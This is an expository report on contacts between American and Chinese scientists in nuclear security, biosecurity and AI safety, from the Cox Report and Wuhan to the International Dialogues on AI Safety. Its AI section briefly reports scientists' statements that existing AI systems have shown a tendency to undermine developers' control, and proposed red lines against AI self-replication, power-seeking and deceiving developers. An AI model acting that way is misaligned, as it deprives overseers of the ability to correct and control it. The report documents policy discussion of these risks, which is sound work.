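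The United States had already refused to help China with permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. Chinese specialists asked about them during Agnew's visit, and he passed the request to Washington. Energy Department officials replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This was a weak reason, since the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, and China had possessed them since 1964.

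Refusing may not have kept China from getting the lock technology either. Russian weapons scientists were working in Mianyang by May 1993, and in 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with locks, though they had no proof. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the American experience with locks to suggest that talks with China about AI might be safer if they covered risk management and incident reporting rather than technical matters.

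### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American warhead carried on submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads. Suspicion fell on the weapons laboratories. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee extended its inquiry to the laboratories and published its findings in May 1999.

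The Cox Report said that China had stolen warhead designs, and it treated the laboratory exchanges as part of the problem. In passages quoted in Di Capua's *The Cox Report and the US* (1999), the committee argued that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet their American colleagues outside official sessions, which made the Americans easier to target. This charge was very hard to answer because the committee only had to show that the exchanges created an opportunity, not that a particular secret had leaked during one. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the beginning and taken steps to control it.

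The formal programme cannot have been the source of the W88 information, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. This does not rule out the less formal visits, which had been going on since 1978. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also noted that scientific contacts could help with nuclear safety and nonproliferation, and asked for a separate assessment of those contacts.

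By then the suspect in the affair was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist whom Los Alamos dismissed in March 1999. Prosecutors later had him held in solitary confinement for nine months. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, though Hecker regards his security violations as egregious.

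The Chinese government broke off contact with the American laboratories, and American officials discouraged any attempt to restore it. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact. His superior, General Qian Shaojun, would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Obama administration would not sign such a letter either.

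The Cox Report had hurt the Chinese scientists too, which helps explain Qian's demand. Many people in China believed the report and concluded that the heroes of the national bomb programme had stolen their ideas. Hu told Hecker that it had damaged both Hu and Qian personally. American officials could hardly call the exchanges beneficial without contradicting a report that many in Congress still believed.

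Cooperation on nuclear security resumed, but mostly with Chinese civilian institutes. After the attacks of September 2001, both governments wanted to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, their experts improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017) describes a decade of joint work to convert a Chinese-built reactor in Ghana to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The weapons scientists in Mianyang mostly stayed out, and Chinese participants were instructed not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

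### Why the academies' talks survived

The Mianyang academy's scientists refused to deal with the American laboratories after 1999 but kept meeting the National Academies' committee. Hu Side had been a leading figure in both channels, so a lack of personal trust cannot explain the difference. A lack of official control cannot explain it either, because officials controlled the laboratories' programme far more closely than the committee's meetings.

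The academies were less exposed to political attack. They did not have to bring Chinese scientists into weapons laboratories, and private foundations covered the costs of the academies' committee when the talks began. The talks involved no equipment and produced no public reports, so a hostile committee in Congress had little to investigate and no programme to cancel. They also had less to offer, because discussion could not protect stored plutonium the way sensors and alarms could.

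The two political shocks also differed in whether the talks themselves were at issue. In 1989 the Americans objected to the Chinese government's treatment of protesters, so the talks could resume two years later without anyone having to defend them. In 1999 the contacts between scientists were the alleged offence. Restarting them meant asking an official to declare that they had involved no wrongdoing, and few politicians had anything to gain from that. This single comparison suggests, but cannot prove, that scientific exchanges are more likely to survive a political dispute when they are not its subject.

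The best-documented result of the surviving channel is the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which defines about 1,000 terms and draws on 20 years of joint discussions. Terminology had caused real problems in the exchanges. Nancy Hayden of Sandia, who took part in the laboratory exchanges, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that Chinese scientists recoiled when Americans insisted on "transparency" because the word reminded them of the forced confessions of the Cultural Revolution. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) lists other terms that needed precise definitions, such as "nuclear deterrence" and "strategic defense".

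According to the National Academies, the experts' glossary led the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain to write an official one, which they presented at the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a modest achievement, but few other claims about the talks' influence are supported by such a clear link between the experts' work and a government document. American and Chinese experts have since compiled a glossary of AI terms.

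The academies have also reused the format of these talks with other countries and in a new field, where, as at Pugwash, they had to find new experts. According to the National Academies, the talks began with Soviet scientists in 1981, Chinese scientists in 1988 and Indian scientists in 1999. The dialogue with China has since added a second strand on cyber security, military uses of computing and crisis management. Its Chinese participants come from military cyber institutes, whereas those in the nuclear strand come from the weapons establishment (the National Academies list them separately). The academies' work with China on biosafety and biosecurity is a separate collaboration with virologists and public health specialists.

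### Contacts in 2026

The two governments have never had a regular official dialogue on strategic nuclear weapons (Santoro, 2022), and unofficial talks were partly meant to prepare the way for one. According to CGSR, a research centre at Livermore, a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on such talks over 15 years, then stopped in 2019 because fewer Chinese experts were taking part and China still would not agree to official talks. The sponsor wanted official talks, which the experts could not deliver, and no spying charge was involved this time. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises Stanford's technical work with Chinese nuclear experts, which ended in 2020.

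Officials met for arms control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks pessimism among Chinese experts very likely contributed to the suspension. At unofficial talks in Shanghai, one Chinese expert said that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone, and others were only slightly more hopeful. Their opinions reached senior officials. This explanation is a guess about a closed government, but experts with access to leaders can also advise them to stop talking.

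Chinese participants disagree about how much dialogue is still possible. Liu (2024), in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, argues that China and the United States should be able to build a framework for managing their rivalry, since Washington and Moscow did so during the Cold War. A Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026) blames the United States for the lack of dialogue, accusing it of never taking Chinese concerns seriously.

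Official cooperation on nuclear security has also stopped, but experts still meet. On 28 and 29 July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and two Chinese bodies held the latest of several rounds of dialogue since 2018. NTI reports that participants came from research centres and technical institutes in both countries. They met outside Beijing at a nuclear security centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. The United States had supplied much of the centre's laboratory equipment.

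## Biosecurity experts and the US–China break after COVID-19

Biosecurity is the work of preventing people from causing disease outbreaks, by accident or on purpose, and limiting the harm if they do. In the 2010s, American and Chinese specialists cooperated on the safety of high-security laboratories, including one in Wuhan. After COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan at the end of 2019, these contacts became grounds for suspicion, as exchanges between nuclear laboratories had after the Cox Report, and much of the official cooperation ended. But scientists from the two countries have since written a code of conduct together and signed a joint warning about a technology that has not been developed yet.

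### Four kinds of expert

People who work on biosecurity come from at least four backgrounds, and they tend to start from different dangers:

| Group | Usual starting point | Usual proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bench scientists | An accident or a surprising result in a laboratory | Safety rules that scientists help to write and apply |
| Public health specialists | An outbreak from any source, including nature | Surveillance, vaccines and stronger health systems |
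| Arms controllers | A state that secretly develops biological weapons | Treaties, declarations and inspections |
| Defence analysts | An attack by a state or a terrorist group | Detection, defences and ways to identify the attacker |

The groups overlap. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for American biosecurity largely in the defence analysts' terms, with a chapter on how identifying an attacker could deter attacks. But its contributors include Ashish Jha, a physician who coordinated the White House's response to COVID-19.

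Bench scientists had their greatest success at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how risky they were. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over time when the feared harms did not appear.

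The Asilomar biologists shared a causal account, standards of evidence and a policy aim, and they changed policy quickly because NIH paid for much of the research. They managed this partly because the organisers kept the question narrow, leaving biological weapons off the agenda even though the Biological Weapons Convention was to come into force a month later. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building a large secret weapons programme, which no containment rule could have revealed. AI researchers adopted a set of principles at Asilomar in 2017, but they had no funding agency ready to make them conditions for grants.

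### The missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, decades after negotiators set aside the Pugwash network's ideas for inspection. A member country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The consequences of this gap became clear after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped to start Pugwash's work on inspections, spoke to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, and in 1994 they published evidence that the anthrax had come from a military facility. Meselson publicly changed his mind when the evidence changed, as Haas would expect. But he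 could get the facts only by going to Sverdlovsk, despite his good relations with Soviet colleagues.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack. Many arms controllers replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both sides wanted to prevent biological weapons but disagreed about cause and effect, specifically whether inspections would help.

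In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to look at compliance again. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or microbe to give it new properties. The dispute over it began in earnest in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. An American advisory board first asked journals to withhold the details, then agreed to publication.

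In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, estimated that such research had a 0.01 to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic, which could kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, calculated that an accident of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

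The estimates are so far apart because the two sides used different evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on records of accidents in other high-security laboratories, while Fouchier gave much more weight to the precautions in his own laboratory, such as vaccinating staff. No experiment can show which approach is right, since a pandemic from a laboratory would be rare even on the pessimistic estimate.

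The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and resumed it in 2017, with a review of each project. Supporters of stricter rules still disagree on what the rules should be. The latest US policy, from July 2026, bars federal funding for whole categories of such research. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Lipsitch warns that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

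Biosecurity experts as a whole do not meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Nearly all of them want to prevent outbreaks, but they disagree about which danger is most likely, what counts as good evidence and which policies would help. Smaller networks have met the definition on single questions, as the biologists at Asilomar did.

### Galveston and Wuhan

The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that first appeared in China, gave the American and Chinese governments a reason to cooperate. China decided to build a laboratory of the highest safety level at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and France agreed in 2004 to help design it. Much of the American help with safety came from the Galveston National Laboratory at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB).

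According to UTMB's *GNL In the News* (2020), the relationship began in 2013 and grew through a dialogue sponsored by the two countries' academies of science, with help from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. The academies held workshops on new infections and laboratory safety, including in Wuhan in 2017 and Harbin in 2019. Galveston also trained scientists from China and dozens of other countries in high-containment work (UTMB, *Galveston bio lab explains connections to Wuhan*, 2021).

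James Le Duc, who directed the Galveston laboratory, and Zhiming Yuan, who directed the one in Wuhan, called in a 2018 editorial in *Science* for a network in which high-security laboratories could share their experience of safety. These specialists shared professional standards and a modest aim. They were passing on established practice rather than trying to change what either government wanted, so they looked more like members of a profession than an epistemic community.

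Official cooperation was already shrinking before the pandemic. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in Beijing from 47 to about 14 since President Trump first took office. In January 2018, American diplomats who had visited the Wuhan laboratory warned Washington that the laboratory was short of trained staff. The columnist Josh Rogin, who revealed their cables in April 2020, wrote that the diplomats had argued for more American support for the laboratory. By then many readers saw the cables as evidence that the laboratory had caused the pandemic.

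### How the contacts became suspect

Emails obtained by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has pressed for an investigation of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, show that in early 2020 Le Duc urged scientists there to investigate whether the virus could have come from their institute. He sent them many specific questions about their work, according to the group's *Biosafety expert close to Wuhan Institute of Virology urged associates there*. His relationship with the institute let him ask these questions directly, which few American officials could have done.

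The same relationship soon looked bad. U.S. Right to Know's *U.S. virologist let Wuhan scientists revise his Congressional briefing* reports that Le Duc allowed scientists at the institute to edit a briefing for Congress. Scientists often ask experts to check a text, but these experts were themselves under suspicion. The group also obtained a State Department memo in which officials worried that Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's research on bat coronaviruses, had worked with so many foreign virologists that some "might be doing her a favor".

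The memo describes a real problem. The virologists who knew Wuhan's research best had often learned about it by working with the people who did it, which may also have biased them. Shi said she had compared the new virus with those in her laboratory and found no match, but outsiders could not check her records. Neither the WHO nor the Biological Weapons Convention gave anyone a right to inspect the laboratory.

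The experts also relied on different evidence. Many virologists thought the virus had come from animals because early cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals. Intelligence analysts gave weight to the Wuhan Institute of Virology's research, its safety record and the Chinese government's secrecy. The CIA concluded in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information.

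American officials acted long before anyone could settle the question:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | NIH ended a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute |
| April 2020 | The Education Department asked the University of Texas for records of its dealings with the institute |
| September 2023 | The health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, after it failed to hand over laboratory records |
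| January 2025 | The health department barred EcoHealth Alliance for five years |
| May 2025 | President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", with China as the example |
| July 2026 | The White House approved a policy barring federal funding for any life sciences research in such countries |

China also made cooperation harder. In 2021 it rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of investigation, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Its officials suggested that the virus might have come from the United States and called for an inspection of Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory. Since April 2025, the White House has used a page of its website to argue that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

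The July 2026 policy covers much more than the research that started the argument. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, and bars federal funding for it anywhere. For countries of concern, the funding ban covers all life sciences research. The policy does not ban international collaboration in general, and it leaves privately funded research to later rules or legislation. Universities that fail to report forbidden work could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

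*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, reports objections from the American Society for Microbiology. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards but wanted more spending on facilities and training instead of bans. Galveston's work with Wuhan had been an attempt to spread those standards. If the Wuhan laboratory was unsafe, ending such work removed one of the few ways American specialists could improve it. But ending it may have been wise if the training had also helped the laboratory take on riskier projects, as critics suspect. The public evidence does not show which effect was larger.

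### The Tianjin guidelines

While governments argued about Wuhan, two university centres worked together on rules for scientists. The Chinese government had proposed a model code of conduct for biologists in 2015, according to Tianjin University. The university's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted a version, which China and Pakistan submitted to the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in 2016.

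From January 2021 the Tianjin centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security turned this draft into a shorter set of principles. They worked with the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, and in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, according to the Partnership. In May 2021, while this work was under way, President Biden gave American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on where the virus had come from. The two governments therefore tolerated, and even assisted, a joint biosecurity project at one of the worst moments in their dispute over the virus's origin.

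The ten guidelines call on scientists and institutions to:

- uphold ethical standards and follow the relevant laws
- consider how others could misuse their research, and manage the risks at every stage
- protect the people and animals involved in their studies
- train researchers, and take care over how they publish sensitive results
- engage with the public, oversee research properly and cooperate across borders

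The steering committee of the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies, endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. The signatories of its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) include Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. In September, China's mission to the United Nations sent the guidelines to the Secretary-General. Its *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021) credits both universities and discussions among scientists from 21 countries.

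The guidelines are voluntary and very general, which probably made agreement easier. They do not specify which experiments are too dangerous, so Lipsitch and Fouchier could both accept them. China also had a diplomatic reason to sponsor them, because doing so made it look responsible when other governments were accusing it of carelessness. The InterAcademy Partnership urged the members of the weapons convention to endorse the guidelines, but they did not do so at their 2022 review conference.

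Even so, the project survived a crisis that ended the Galveston link. Like the academies' nuclear talks after 1999, it involved no access to sensitive laboratories. Johns Hopkins also had no laboratory partnership in Wuhan for Congress to investigate. Some contacts can apparently avoid suspicion even when their whole field becomes politically sensitive.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses one form of the building blocks of proteins and one form of the building blocks of DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Think Global Health estimates that scientists could do so within 10 to 30 years of December 2024.

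Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them. If mirror bacteria escaped and spread, they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems. The researchers stressed that their analysis was uncertain, but they could not rule out this outcome.

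The 38 authors came from these countries, going by the first institution that Adamala and colleagues list for each:

| Country | Authors |
|---|---|
| United States | 26 |
| Britain | 4 |
| China | 3 |
| France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore | 1 each |

One of the Americans also has a post in Brazil. The Chinese authors are Chenli Liu of the Shenzhen Institute of Synthetic Biology, Shanghai plant scientist Xinguang Zhu, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. The group's fields include synthetic biology, immunology, plant disease, ecology, evolution, planetary science and biosecurity.

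Zhang belongs to the Tianjin centre that drafted the code of conduct, and Inglesby, another author, directs the centre at Johns Hopkins that worked on it. They and their co-authors also name the Tianjin guidelines as an inspiration. Together, the shared people, their institutions and the printed acknowledgement are unusually good evidence that people carried ideas from one piece of work to the other. Both pieces of work are in biosecurity, however, so the ideas have not yet crossed into another field.

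The policy argument starts from the limited benefits of creating mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines, but scientists can make them without creating a whole organism. Built-in safeguards could reduce the danger of an accident, but someone could deliberately remove them. Treatments could protect some people and crops, but not whole ecosystems. The paper therefore recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. It also proposed controls on a few of the technologies that would make such bacteria possible, while leaving most related research unrestricted.

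The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community well on this one question. They share an account of the danger, a published analysis that others can check and a clear policy aim. Most were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves but abandoned that goal because of the evidence. They also promised to reconsider if someone produced strong evidence that mirror life would be safe. But they gave up fairly little, since no company sells mirror organisms and the research was at least a decade from success. The firms that gave up CFCs already had factories and customers.

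### From the paper to policy

The authors took the warning to other scientists in 2025. Mirror life was on the agenda at a February meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and the authors also planned events in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Institut Pasteur's Paris event, which the new Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helped to organise, combined a public symposium, streamed online, with closed workshops for biologists, lawyers, ethicists and officials. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) records a grant of $30,000 for such dialogues. The immunologist David Relman, one of the authors, also presented the case to the American Society for Microbiology, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

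By 2026 few experts defended making mirror organisms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees it is a bad idea, but finds that preventing their creation is proving difficult. Scientists disagree about where permitted research should stop and, according to Huxiu, about whether to impose a ban now. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou is one of the leading groups working on mirror-image molecules, did not sign the 2024 paper. A limit on such work would need the support of people like Zhu as well as biosecurity experts.

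The United States has gone further than most governments. Its July 2026 policy classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so bars federal funding for it. The scientists had asked funders to do this 19 months earlier, and hardly anyone else was campaigning on the subject, so they probably influenced the decision. They were also lucky that the administration was already writing a ban on risky biology because of the dispute over COVID-19, and could cover mirror life by adding a footnote.

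The ban does not stop private laboratories or other countries, and as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against such research, according to Huxiu. Officials are still learning about the subject. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and four colleagues at RAND (2026), sets out the basic facts for officials who meet the idea in briefings or research proposals. One of those colleagues, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the original warning.

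The American policy adopts one of the scientists' recommendations but works against another. Adamala and colleagues wanted any research on defences against mirror bacteria to be open and international, so that no country would suspect another of preparing a weapon. The 2025 order implies that China is a country of concern, in which case a joint project there could not receive American federal money. The scientists could still meet and publish together with private funding, but they would have no official channel for turning their agreement into a joint commitment.

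When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel for AI, with a regular dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. None of the eight outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) concerns biosecurity.

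## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme AI risks

Scientists from China and the West had been meeting privately about extreme AI risks for almost three years when the two governments announced their AI incident channel. These risks are large-scale harms from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The best-known meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have produced five joint statements since October 2023. Some proposals in the statements resemble what officials later agreed to discuss, but trade negotiators run the official talks, and there is little public evidence that the scientists influenced those talks.

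### From Ditchley Park to Shanghai

Four computer scientists started the dialogues. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who both later worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, have each won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

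The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023. About 20 people signed a statement in which they asked governments to make developers register their most capable models and submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to track AI incidents and set red lines that would require a developer to shut a system down. They wrote that developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Officials had already negotiated the summit's declaration, so the statement came too late to affect it.

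In March 2024 a larger group met in Beijing, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. They proposed five "red lines", things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its developers, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers, who did not name the officials, reported that they were enthusiastic.

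The Beijing signatories wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The record of Pugwash supports only a weaker claim.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was a joint project with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. In their statement, the signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning a benefit that no country can keep to itself. They proposed agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, a framework requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and research into how to verify claims by developers and states. They presented the statement to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

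In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai, in partnership with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute that Yao heads. This time they wrote more about evidence than about possibilities, saying that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety testing before and after release. They also called for red lines that an international body could help verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

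Every one of these meetings has ended with a public declaration, whereas Pugwash came to rely less on declarations after 1961. A published text lets outsiders see what the participants agreed on. It also encourages wording that everyone can accept, and it doesn't show which arguments changed participants' minds.

### The London statement

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. The full text appears in English and Chinese in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua. The report does not mention any presentation to officials.

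The London statement is about people who misuse AI, and it treats loss of control as a later danger. The signatories argue that AI lets less skilled criminals, terrorists and lone attackers cause harm, and increases the harm that skilled ones can cause. They expect attackers with minimal capacity to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They give no date for biological misuse but consider it "not far behind".

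The signatories' evidence on biology is fairly specific. Within two years, leading AI systems went from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. Controlled studies found that AI helped people write virology protocols much more than internet access alone did. By mid-2025, the systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This evidence falls far short of showing that a novice could make a weapon, and the signatories do not claim otherwise.

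| | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Leading AI countries build their own capacity to test models; agreed thresholds trigger tests and delays before release | Leading AI countries test how much models help experts and non-experts; authorities get early access to the riskiest systems |
| Access | Trusted defenders use new models first; developers check the identity of people who use the strongest ones | Only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities and datasets |
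| Models anyone can download | Delays matter most here, because developers cannot recall a released model | Developers remove dangerous biological material from the training data |
| Wider defences | Protect hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure; replace old software; share signs of attacks | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; improve disease surveillance, protective equipment and air filtration |

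The most demanding proposal is for governments to write the thresholds for cyber capabilities into a "legal compact" rather than depend on voluntary promises. The signatories say the United States and China have the greatest responsibility for coordination.

This is the clearest attempt in the series to causally link two global risks. The link would become substantive only if governments on both sides accepted it, as with the *International AI Safety Report*'s findings on biological weapons.

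The London group also wants tiers of oversight, modelled on biosafety levels, for AI models that could help people make pathogens. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. The signatories may not have taken the idea directly from biologists, because the AI company Anthropic had modelled its safety levels on the biological ones in 2023 and AI specialists already knew the comparison well.

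The English and Chinese versions differ in places. The English text says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English describes some damage from cyberattacks as "now likely", and the Chinese describes it as hard to avoid. These differences don't change the recommendations, but it is odd that two texts meant to express a consensus disagree by a factor of about ten on how much could be lost.

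### A glossary, a go-between and a new association

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a quieter dialogue, mainly on military AI, since October 2019. It fits the usual description of a Track II dialogue better than the scientists' meetings do, because its participants are mostly security specialists and former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. Her first American counterpart was John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. In 2020 the two described discussions about which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI and how much human oversight such weapons need.

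In 2024 a working group from this dialogue published a glossary of AI terms with agreed definitions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety may seem to be inviting China to discuss national security. The project closely resembles the nuclear glossary that American and Chinese experts published in 2008. The working group may have copied the idea from the nuclear field, but any two groups with translation problems might think of writing a glossary. A participant's account of where the idea came from would help settle this.

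Unlike the nuclear glossary, the AI glossary has not yet led to an official version. When the two governments announced their new dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are otherwise almost identical. Officials evidently understood each other well enough to sign. But many AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an agreement about incidents involving superintelligence could, if read literally, exclude every existing system.

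Much of the everyday contact between the two research communities goes through Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that Brian Tse founded in 2020. It publishes English-language reports on Chinese work on AI safety, brings foreign speakers to Chinese conferences and advises Chinese developers on managing risk. Tse was among the first people to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI. The appeal's *Individual Signatories* lists him with the heads of several Western campaign groups and Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

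Concordia helps spread ideas across borders, which experts usually do themselves in Peter Haas's theory. A specialised intermediary can do this faster, but a few people then choose which Chinese papers foreigners hear about. A Western reader of Concordia's reports could easily overestimate how much attention the average Chinese AI researcher gives to extreme risks.

Singapore, which is on friendly terms with both governments, has become a third meeting place. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities, to agree on what AI safety research should study. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A second meeting followed in May 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its participants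 updated the list to reflect the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse. The Singapore participants asked less of governments than those at Beijing or London did, and their consensus was easier to reach because researchers who disagree about regulation can still agree that a question deserves study.

The network gained something like its own institution in February 2025, when Fu Ying, Yao and others presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris. Foreign governments had been founding AI safety institutes and wanted to know whom to talk to in China. The association links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In an analysis that June, the Carnegie Endowment found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did less of its own model testing than the British or American institutes.

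The association could make the network's influence more lasting, but it is hard to judge how much authority the Chinese government has given it. Speaking to foreigners on China's behalf doesn't necessarily give the association much say in what China does.

### Do they meet Haas's definition?

The participants share the general values of preventing mass casualties and keeping humans in control of AI, but their reasons vary. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) traces much of the Western field to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Few of the senior Chinese participants came to the subject that way. They are more likely to speak of keeping AI reliable and controllable, in language close to their government's.

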